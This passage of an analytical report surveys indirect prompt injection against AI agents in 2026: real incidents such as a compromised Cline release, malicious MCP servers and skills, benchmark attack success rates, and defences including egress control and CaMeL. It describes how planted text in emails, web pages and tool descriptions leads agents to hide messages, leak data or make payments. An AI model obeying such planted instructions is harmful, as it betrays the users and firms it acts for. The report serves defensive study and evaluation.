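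The researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February. Cline fixed it within 30 minutes of publication. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the theft of the credentials to 27 January, before the fix. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that one publishing token still worked on 17 February, and an unknown person used it to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program.

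The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. According to Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), the only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, an unrelated and non-malicious agent. Cline published a corrected version, revoked the token and switched to a publishing method that verifies where each release comes from.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines could be lower, because automated systems also download packages. The owners of those machines got an agent they hadn't asked for, with full access to their computers. This harmed them, but far less than a password-stealing program would have, and the same token could have delivered one. The attacker may not have been a criminal. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* found that the same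 account had broken into a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and judged the evidence consistent with a research demonstration.

Some people have lost data through hostile add-ons that didn't depend on prompt injection. BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-powered email systems* describes postmark-mcp, a server for sending email whose code also passed users' messages to an outsider. Unlike Invariant's fact-of-the-day server, it was used in a real attack and didn't need to fool the model. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* describes the ClawHavoc campaign, which placed 44 malicious "skills" in a store for OpenClaw users. People downloaded them more than 12,500 times, and each download installed a program that steals credentials.

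Check Point Research also cites Microsoft's discovery of 50 cases in which ordinary businesses, 31 in all, hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking a link once left a lasting note in the user's assistant to treat the company as a trusted source. An employee who later asked that assistant to compare suppliers could get a skewed answer without knowing why.

### Criminal use in 2026

In the largest theft in the agent news of autumn 2026, the attacker used their own agents rather than hijacking a company's assistant. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one operator used agents to automate more than 100 attacks, broke into 27 organizations and stole more than 600,000 card records. A company doesn't avoid this danger by keeping its own assistant away from its mailbox, so the case shouldn't count against connecting one.

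Separate evidence suggests that criminals are now targeting customers' agents. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that they were developing tools to do this. In October, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Sublime Security, which reported the invoice campaign the same month, also found injections in criminal email. Adding hidden text to a phishing email takes almost no effort, so criminals may include it even if it seldom works.

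Live websites also carry planted instructions, and *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers examples. According to VPN Central's summary, *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, Unit 42 found 22 ways of constructing the hostile text. The attackers' goals included making unauthorized transactions, stealing sensitive information, destroying data and improving search rankings. One page contained 24 separate attempts.

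Google searched a large public archive of web pages for planted prompt injections. Most were pranks, attempts to influence search results or simple experiments, and few were sophisticated, according to a summary on daily.dev. Detections of malicious injections still rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* gives examples ranging from instructions to imitate a bird to instructions to delete the files on a user's machine.

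Check Point Research cites another scan, of 1.2 billion web addresses, that found about 15,300 planted instructions, or roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that human visitors don't see. Check Point also cites ten verified cases aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys. All these figures count planted text and don't measure how many agents read it or how many of those followed it.

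### Reading Check Point's detection figures

Check Point sells security software, including protection for AI systems, so it can count the malicious prompts its own detectors flag. Its researchers sorted these prompts by length. The detection rate for short ones stayed about level in early 2026, while the rate for long ones rose roughly fivefold between March and May and approached 1%. An injection in a web page or document usually reaches the model inside a long block of text, so Check Point Research considers the increase consistent with indirect prompt injection becoming an operational threat. In its web summary, Check Point Research uses the slightly more cautious phrase "more operationally relevant".

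It isn't clear what the 1% is a share of. The summary refers to 1% of observed prompts and the full report to 1% of everything observed, but the chart beside it plots separate median rates for short and long payloads. If the 1% is the share of long prompts that the detector flagged, and one prompt in ten is long, those flagged prompts make up only 0.1% of all prompts. Check Point Research doesn't give the number of prompts alongside the finding, so a reader can't tell how many attacks it represents.

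Another difficulty is that when hostile prompts are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 prompts in a million are hostile, and that a detector catches 90 of them but also flags one in every 200 harmless prompts. It will raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real. These numbers are invented, but Google ran into the same problem when it scanned the web. False positives overwhelmed its early searches, partly because research papers about prompt injection contain examples of it.

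Long prompts may make this worse, since they give a detector more text in which to find something suspicious. Check Point Research notes that prompts have grown to include whole web pages, documents and output from other tools. A change in customers or in the detector could also move the rate. But a detector that had simply become more sensitive would probably have flagged more short prompts too, and it didn't. The fivefold rise is therefore decent evidence that the material reaching agents changed that spring, though three months is a short period.

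Even a perfect count of attempts would not measure losses, because blocked attempts cause none. Actual counts also leave out hostile prompts that the detector misses, and the customer may lose a great deal if the agent obeys one. The web archive Google used leaves out pages behind a login, and Google set social media aside for a later study. Scans of public pages also don't cover private email, where a purchasing assistant would encounter much of its hostile text.

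### Are the losses small, or just hard to see?

This record could mean that people overstate the risk. Researchers have described the attack publicly since 2023 and companies have connected a great many agents, yet in the clearest case with real victims, the attack installed a harmless program. Many of the warnings come from firms that sell protection. Demonstrations also tend to assume conditions that favour the attacker, such as a user who approves everything. Criminals have other methods that work well, including those used against the 27 organizations in Ofonagoro's account, and might not bother with one that works only some of the time. A manager who knows a dozen firms with connected agents, and has never heard of a loss at any of them, has some reason to feel reassured.

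Alternatively, thefts may be happening without anyone noticing. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, the agent used the reviewer's legitimate permissions throughout, so its activity looked authorized. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) warned about instructions that outsiders insert into tool descriptions. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) reports that such descriptions can make an agent leak data through tool calls the company has approved. According to thenote.app's *Microsoft Warns Poisoned MCP Tool Descriptions Can Make AI Agents Leak Data*, every step looks routine, and the default settings may raise no alarm.

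daily.dev's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* describes a login flaw in a Microsoft agent that helps run cloud systems. This was an ordinary software flaw, not a prompt injection. Anyone with a valid account at any organization could eavesdrop on another organization's agent, including the commands it ran and the credentials it handled. The eavesdropping left no trace on the victim's side, so a company that relied on its own records would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

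Although its outcome was mild, the Cline incident gives some reason to think that other losses go unnoticed. The altered package was released three weeks after the credentials were stolen. The public learned of the theft because the attacker used the token on a registry where anyone can inspect a release. If an attacker had quietly copied a customer list instead, nobody would have had a similar reason to investigate.

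A customer that discovers its agent has leaked data may also not disclose it, because it has little to gain from doing so unless the law or a contract requires it. Security firms or independent researchers found the flaws in all five main cases, and none of the five became public because a customer announced a leak by its own agent. Nobody has a good estimate of what fraction of thefts become public. A handful of known thefts would mean about ten in all if one in two became public, and several thousand if one in a thousand did.

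The lack of known losses is probably more reassuring about payments than about data. If an agent pays an attacker instead of a supplier, the supplier will eventually ask for its money, so a large wave of such fraud would be hard to miss, though firms might record it as ordinary invoice fraud without asking whether an employee or an agent was deceived. Copying a contract leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed. A firm can trust its own clean record on data only if it logs each of the agent's tool calls with the text that was in its context beforehand, and somebody reads the logs.

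## How often attacks succeed against current agents

In tests from the second half of 2026, single prepared attacks on the best models usually failed, and attacks on products with all safeguards switched on almost never worked. But an automated attacker with enough practice on the test tasks could still take over some of the same models most of the time. Published attack success rates against one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, range from 0% to 91%, so a rate means little to a buyer who doesn't know how the test was run.

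### What a success rate measures

The attack success rate measures how often an attacker reaches the goal, such as making the purchasing assistant send out a price list. Some testers report the share of all attempts that succeed. Others allow a fixed number of attempts, k, at each test scenario and report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The second method usually gives a higher rate from the same results, because a scenario counts as a successful attack even if only one attempt in 200 worked.

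If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has about a 7% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and about a 63% chance in 200.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be very inaccurate. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 includes a test in which the model operates a computer through its screen. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. The formula predicts at least one success in about nine scenarios, but all 15 or so successes came in one scenario.

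When some scenarios are weaker than others, applying the formula to the average success rate overstates how many scenarios fall. This is because repeated successes against a weak scenario raise the average without adding to the number of scenarios lost. VentureBeat reports a similar gap for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which also worked through a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives near certainty of a success long before the 200th attempt, but the actual success rate by then was 78.6%.

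Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who sees how an agent responded can improve the next email, so the tenth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. The formula doesn't include this effect, or the chance each failure gives the victim to notice and block the sender.

Whether attempts succeed independently matters less to an attacker who doesn't mind which company gets hit, because the expected number of successes in k attempts is kp either way, where p is the success rate per attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, that email would hijack one agent on average. Some mailings might hijack several agents and others none, because many recipients will be running the same model with the same settings.

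The success rate also depends on how the attacker works. Some tests replay a fixed set of attacks. Others use an adaptive attacker, who sees how a defence responds and adjusts the attack, which is much harder to withstand. The rate also depends on whether the testers attack a bare model or a finished product, in which other software checks what the model reads and does. Those checks come with the product, but a firm that builds its own agent on the model may have to supply them itself.

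### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents for prize money. Gray Swan, which sells attack testing for AI systems, ran the competition with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

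In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through a legitimate task, and the participant wrote one piece of the material it was reading. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The participant writes text in a marketing email to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. The purchasing assistant's disguised payment to a criminal would meet both conditions.

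Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. Overall, attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools, such as those for email or finance (4.8%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

The overall success rate of 3.2% depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before asking for a verdict, and Dziemian and colleagues count all of these trials. Of the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted for judging, 12.8% succeeded.

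Unlike a criminal, the participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. That bound seems a little low, because successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas. More skilled attackers might have done better.

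The results give little evidence that a company can protect itself by choosing a more capable model. Across the 13 models, scores on a hard science test were only weakly related to robustness, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The model family mattered more. Attacks also transferred between models, mostly from more robust models to less robust ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the less robust models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses can therefore develop attacks against the most robust one and have a decent chance of success on the others.

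### How far the rates fell during 2026

Anthropic's browser tests show the clearest drop in attack success. Professional testers wrote attacks for a set of web environments, and the attacker got 10 attempts at each environment. Anthropic tested the agent in Claude Cowork, a product that can use a browser, both without safeguards and with auto mode, the company's strongest set of safeguards. In auto mode, probes inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

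| Model, with extended reasoning on | Test set | Successful attempts, bare | Scenarios lost, bare | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios lost, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
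| Claude Fable 5 | September | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the attack success rate without safeguards to about an eighth. Turning on auto mode for Opus 4.8 cut successes from roughly 400 in 1,290 attempts to one. Opus 4.8 with auto mode was therefore much safer than Opus 5 without it, so anyone choosing between a model upgrade and auto mode should probably consider auto mode first. The figures without safeguards don't describe Cowork as customers get it, because Anthropic always runs the probes there, even with auto mode off.

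Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

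By September the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts, the lowest yet, but Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% in less than six weeks. The newer attacks probably explain most of that increase, although in the September run an older model also answered some requests in place of Opus 5. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate outside Anthropic, at 9.2%, and most other companies' models were between 24% and 53%.

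Customers who buy Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.1, may still have some requests answered by an older one. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in sessions that had switched to an older model. In one coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid answer, and 9.26% of all attack attempts succeeded. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, but those may have contained milder attacks, since the classifier had let them through.

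These rates have fallen partly because the tests are getting old. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the new ones. But Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same attacks in the July browser test, where attacks succeeded in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Opus 5. That drop is too large to dismiss as an artefact.

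### FrontierBreach and long office tasks

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark whose November 2026 leaderboard includes more recent models, gives less reassuring results. PromptArmor took professional tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark, and planted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in the real world. In one task, the agent must analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission.

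| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
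| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The published percentages all fit a total of 210 results per model. If so, 2.4% is five successful attacks and 10.0% is 21. With so few successes, the order near the top is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and the two Claude models probably isn't. PromptArmor labels its rates "k=5". If this means it ran 42 cases five times each, the uncertainty is larger than the published intervals, because repeated attacks on the same case tend to succeed or fail together.

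PromptArmor advertises the high attack success rates on its benchmark as a merit, arguing that other benchmarks use simplified scenarios and outdated attacks. This deserves some suspicion because PromptArmor sells AI security and gains from alarming numbers. But any tester would look for attacks that work, since a benchmark on which nearly every attack fails can't be used to tell models apart. PromptArmor also reported a low rate, 2.4%, for the model at the top of its list.

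Some companies' newer models do much better on the leaderboard. The attack success rate fell from 33.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% with GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI, and from 91.4% with Grok 4.5 to 33.3% with Grok 4.7 at xAI. But newer models are not always safer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a rate of 50.0%, compared with 31.4% for Kimi K3. Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), did no better than Opus 5, which came out in July.

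### Why Opus 5 scores anywhere from 0% to 91%

Testers have put Opus 5 through enough different tests to show how much the method matters:

| Test of Opus 5 | Attacker | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, auto mode on | Stored attacks by professional testers | Scenarios lost within 10 attempts | 0% |
| Coding, July | Automated, trained on the test scenarios | Attempts | 0.56% |
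| Gray Swan benchmark, July | Stored attacks from competitions | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | The same, with newer attacks added | Success within 15 attempts | 4.8% |
| FrontierBreach | Attacks planted in office tasks | Test cases, k=5 | 10.0% |
| Coding with probes, September | Stronger automated attacker | Attempts | 18.21% |
| Coding without probes, September | Stronger automated attacker | Attempts | 90.93% |

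Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded more often in FrontierBreach than in the Gray Swan benchmark. If PromptArmor's label means up to five attempts, the number of attempts can't explain the difference, because its attacker had fewer chances than Gray Swan's.

The origin of the attacks is a more likely explanation. Gray Swan collected its attacks in competitions against earlier models and kept those that worked on several of them. It also gave each participating developer the attacks against that developer's models, to help make later models more robust. Anthropic could therefore train Opus 5 to resist attacks of this style. That makes the model safer, but it probably also makes the benchmark easier for Claude than unfamiliar attacks would be. PromptArmor generated its attacks separately.

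The tasks also differ. In Gray Swan's original competition, the agent had one turn to respond but could make several tool calls in it. An agent that analyses a bond portfolio reads more material and takes more steps, and a planted instruction may stand out less among them.

Reasoning settings may also contribute. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, while Gray Swan's benchmark used extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem at length before acting. In the September results for screen-operating agents, the automated attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.57% of attempts with thinking off and 0.18% with it on. Thinking had appeared to make little difference in Anthropic's July results, but Gray Swan later discovered that the runs labelled "without thinking" had used it.

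Nobody has published an experiment that separates these causes for Opus 5. Testers would have to change only the effort setting while keeping the task and the attacks the same, then repeat this for each of the other differences. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a similar method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that uses an adaptive attacker and isolates one variable at a time.

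The 91% comes from a new version of Shade. Gray Swan trained it for longer and on more varied attacks, then tested it on the 40 coding scenarios it had been trained on, with 200 attempts at each. It succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in every scenario. The probes cut the share of successful attempts to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded less often, in 56.87% of attempts without the probes and 12.80% with them, and every success without the probes came through a response from Opus 4.8.

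Anthropic rightly calls this a highly permissive threat model, since most criminals can't rehearse 8,000 times on an exact copy of the victim's setup. The result still matters because the July attack success rate for Opus 5, in the same scenarios but against a weaker attacker, was only 0.56%.

### Is browser injection solved?

After the July results, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that Anthropic might have closed the biggest security hole in AI agents. But the article noted that the zero result holds only with auto mode on, and mentioned OpenAI's more pessimistic view.

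There is a fair case for the optimistic reading. The attacks had succeeded against Opus 4.8 on its own in 81 of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always encounters the attack, so the zero doesn't reflect agents that never opened the hostile page, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. One part of auto mode checks what comes in and the other checks what goes out. If each missed one attack in 10 and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in 100 would get past both. In practice, an injection that resembles a supplier's ordinary request might get past both for the same reason, but two checks should still stop more attacks than one.

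Even with zero losses in 129 scenarios, the true loss rate could be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and that assumes the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that agents will meet.

The way the testers made the attacks is a bigger problem. In July Anthropic described the browser test as adaptive, but in September it said that testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to later models. Nobody in this test had the chance to study auto mode and look for a way around it. Anthropic warns in both cards that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security. Dziemian and colleagues make the same point, citing 2025 research by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks got past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%.

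The coding results show what can happen when the attacker improves, but they don't settle the question for browsers. In the coding test, Shade was a much stronger attacker than the one used in the browser test, but it faced only the probes, without the classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The browser test included all the safeguards, but its attacker couldn't adapt to them. Settling the question would require testing the stronger attacker against the full product.

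Anthropic has run more demanding browser tests before. For an earlier release of its Chrome extension, it used an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. Earlier system cards also included a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the latest model. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the July card.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that auto mode stops nearly all the attacks skilled people had devised against a slightly older model, but not the claim that the problem is "solved". This is very useful to many companies, because most of the planted text found on the public web so far is crude. It is much less reassuring for a company with something valuable enough to justify weeks of work by a capable attacker.

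### What vendors publish and what a buyer can infer

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures of the vendors compared here. Its system cards separate coding, screen and browser agents, count both attempts and scenarios, and give results with and without safeguards. They include results that make its models look bad, such as the 90.93%. When the Opus 4.6 card came out in February 2026, VentureBeat treated it as news that one AI developer was publishing such numbers.

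OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection, in which the attacker addresses the model, and 97.13% robust against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The lower figure is the relevant one for a company connecting an agent to its mailbox. It means that 2.87% of indirect attacks worked, nearly 300 times the rate for direct injection. If 2.87% is the success rate for a single attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries. A buyer can't tell whether 97.13% is better or worse than Anthropic's figures without knowing the number of attempts and the type of attacker.

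In an outside comparison by PromptArmor, Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models, had the lowest attack success rate of the 22 models on the leaderboard. A cautious buyer would want to see it tested against an attacker trained to beat it, since Opus 5 also looked excellent before it faced such an attacker.

Comparing models within one test is much more reliable than comparing them across tests. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both the Gray Swan benchmark and FrontierBreach, so that ranking is fairly reliable even though the two tests produced very different rates. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% on one test with Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% on the other would be misleading, because Opus 5's rate was about twice as high on FrontierBreach as on the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark.

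A buyer also needs to check that a test covers the product on offer. The zeros in Anthropic's browser tests apply to customers who use auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A firm that connects the same model to its own mailbox through software it wrote would need to add equivalent checks for those results to apply. Buyers may also want to ask whether the vendor ever substitutes an older model, and which one.

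The firm with the purchasing assistant could use the formula to make a rough estimate. Suppose 20 well-made hostile emails reach its mailbox in a year. At the single-attempt success rates in Gray Swan's July benchmark, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 4% against Opus 5 (0.2% per attempt) and about 47% against GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1%). The true chances are probably lower if the emails resemble each other, and product safeguards would reduce them further. If one of the senders has spent weeks practising on a copy of the assistant, neither figure applies, and the firm should assume that sender's email might work.

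## Safeguards and the functions they cost

Some safeguards work outside the model, so they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. For example, a proxy that blocks every connection to an unknown website will block a hijacked agent's attempt to reach one, however convincing the hostile email was. But it will also block the connection when an employee has a good reason for it, so a company that adopts such a safeguard gives up some useful work.

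### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent that needs all three, and can't restart with an empty context partway through, should act only if a person approves its actions or another reliable check validates them.

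The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta but defines B and C more broadly. B includes sensitive systems and C includes changes to records, so the rule also covers a false payment. The purchasing assistant has all three properties.

The firm loses different functions depending on which property it removes. Without A, the assistant could read mail only from listed suppliers. It would miss quotes from new ones, and a criminal who had broken into a listed supplier's mailbox could still reach the assistant. Without B, it couldn't look up the agreed prices to check invoices against them. Without C, it could still check invoices, but a person would have to make the payments.

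Meta also lets an agent switch between configurations during a session. An agent could browse the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This suits a task that begins with public research and ends with a private report, but not one that requires the agent to return to the web.

Developers still have to decide what counts as sensitive. Andrew Bullen, who heads AI security at the payments company Stripe, calls the combination of untrusted content and a sensitive action a "lethal bifecta", according to *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)* (2026), a summary of his talk that March. An agent that reads suppliers' emails (A) and edits delivery dates (C) passes Meta's rule if nobody has classed the delivery schedule as a sensitive system (B), even though a hostile email could get the agent to change a date and leave a factory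 without parts.

### Restricting where an agent can send data

Egress control limits where an agent can send data, and it is enforced outside the model. Typically, the agent's outgoing connections pass through a proxy that blocks any destination not on an allow-list. This removes the third part of the trifecta, the ability to send data out, or at least limits it to a few known destinations.

Bullen settled on egress control, which restricts agents' outbound traffic, after ruling out two alternatives. Stripe can't keep untrusted content away from its agents, because much of a language model's value comes from reading whatever people give it. It can't take away private data either, since many agents need support tickets and emails. A company can also list the few places an agent needs to contact, which it can't do for every sentence that might hijack the agent.

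Stripe routes all calls to language models through a known proxy, so it can tell which of its services are agents and tag them. An automated check then stops developers from giving a tagged service outbound access without an extra review. Bullen calls this approach containment in *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta*, the abstract of a later version of the talk, and presents it as an alternative to accepting the risk or hobbling the agents.

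A list of permitted websites isn't enough, because an attacker may have an account on one of them. An agent with access to Google Docs, for example, could write customer data into a public document. Stripe therefore sends connections to outside software through its own MCP proxy, Toolshed, which can refuse to write to another company's account even on an approved service.

Agents mainly lose access to the live web. Stripe's agents can search through an OpenAI service that returns cached results without fetching pages. Bullen conceded that this isn't really any safer, since the data in a query now goes to OpenAI. That seems too harsh, because OpenAI is a supplier the company chose, while an attacker's server could belong to anyone. But a cached page is little use to the purchasing assistant when it needs to find out where a shipment is today.

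Egress rules also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools, as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. At the time of Bullen's talk, Stripe was still working on agents that write their own code and call internal services without going through the tools Stripe had labelled.

The added computing time is trivial by comparison. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) presents two permission systems that check every tool call against explicit grants. On 24 tasks with a live model, attackers achieved four of their goals without the checks and none with them. One of the systems added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy.

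But Liu also found a gap that affects any allow-list. A check on each call can confirm that the agent may write to a destination, but it can't detect when an ordinary-looking argument contains a secret from a file the agent read earlier. Capping what may leave during a session stopped such leaks but also blocked unrelated work. To close the gap without blocking that work, the system has to track where each piece of data came from.

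### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, tracks data in this way and also stops untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. Applied to the purchasing assistant, it would go as follows:

1. The employee asks the assistant to pay the invoices that match their purchase orders. A planning model receives this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails or files.
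2. The planning model writes a short Python program. For each new invoice, the program finds the purchase order, compares the amounts, and either pays or puts the invoice on hold.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It stores what the tools return in variables, and the planning model never sees the contents.
4. When the program needs a fact from free text, such as the amount in an email, it asks a second, quarantined model. This model reads the hostile text too, but it has no tools.
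5. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and carries the labels along when the program combines values.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policies. One policy might require that account numbers come from the supplier register. Another might forbid sending contract prices to anyone outside the firm.

The fifth email in the earlier example can no longer make the assistant look up competitors' prices, because the program contains no such step. The assistant still has all three parts of the trifecta, but the attacker can't use one to reach the next.

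Steps 5 and 6 matter as much as the fixed plan. Without them, the quarantined model could extract the attacker's account number from the invoice, and the program would pay that account while following its plan. Hostile text can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, an email that falsely reports a delivery could move an invoice from "hold" to "pay".

CaMeL prevents tasks whose next step depends on something the agent hasn't read yet. If a carrier's page shows that a parcel is in customs and its status is now on another site, an ordinary agent goes to that site. A CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for that step. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks to plans the model had fixed before it received the data. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so someone must document every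 tool.

Later teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL, using GPT-4.1 and with its policies on, completed about 40% of the tasks, while 0.4% of attacks succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues, using a separate setup, measured 75% task completion for GPT-4.1 without protection. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. SecureClaw, a newer system that lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59. *Kairos* and *SecureClaw* both promote competing designs, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, so CaMeL might do somewhat better if its own developers ran it.

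CaMeL reduces the performance of stronger models less. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without data-flow policies, so a firm that adds them should expect a larger drop.

The main finding concerns companies that split work among several agents. In one test, an orchestrating agent asked a database agent for job applicants' details and told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three ran CaMeL. The summary contained text that an attacker had planted in the database, and the orchestrator pasted it into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an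 outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this flaw with multi-CaMeL, which passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It stopped every attack in their test and added little overhead compared with ordinary CaMeL. The flaw is also relevant to Meta's rule, because a new session starts clean only if nobody pastes in text from the old one.

### FIDES: let the plan change, but track trust

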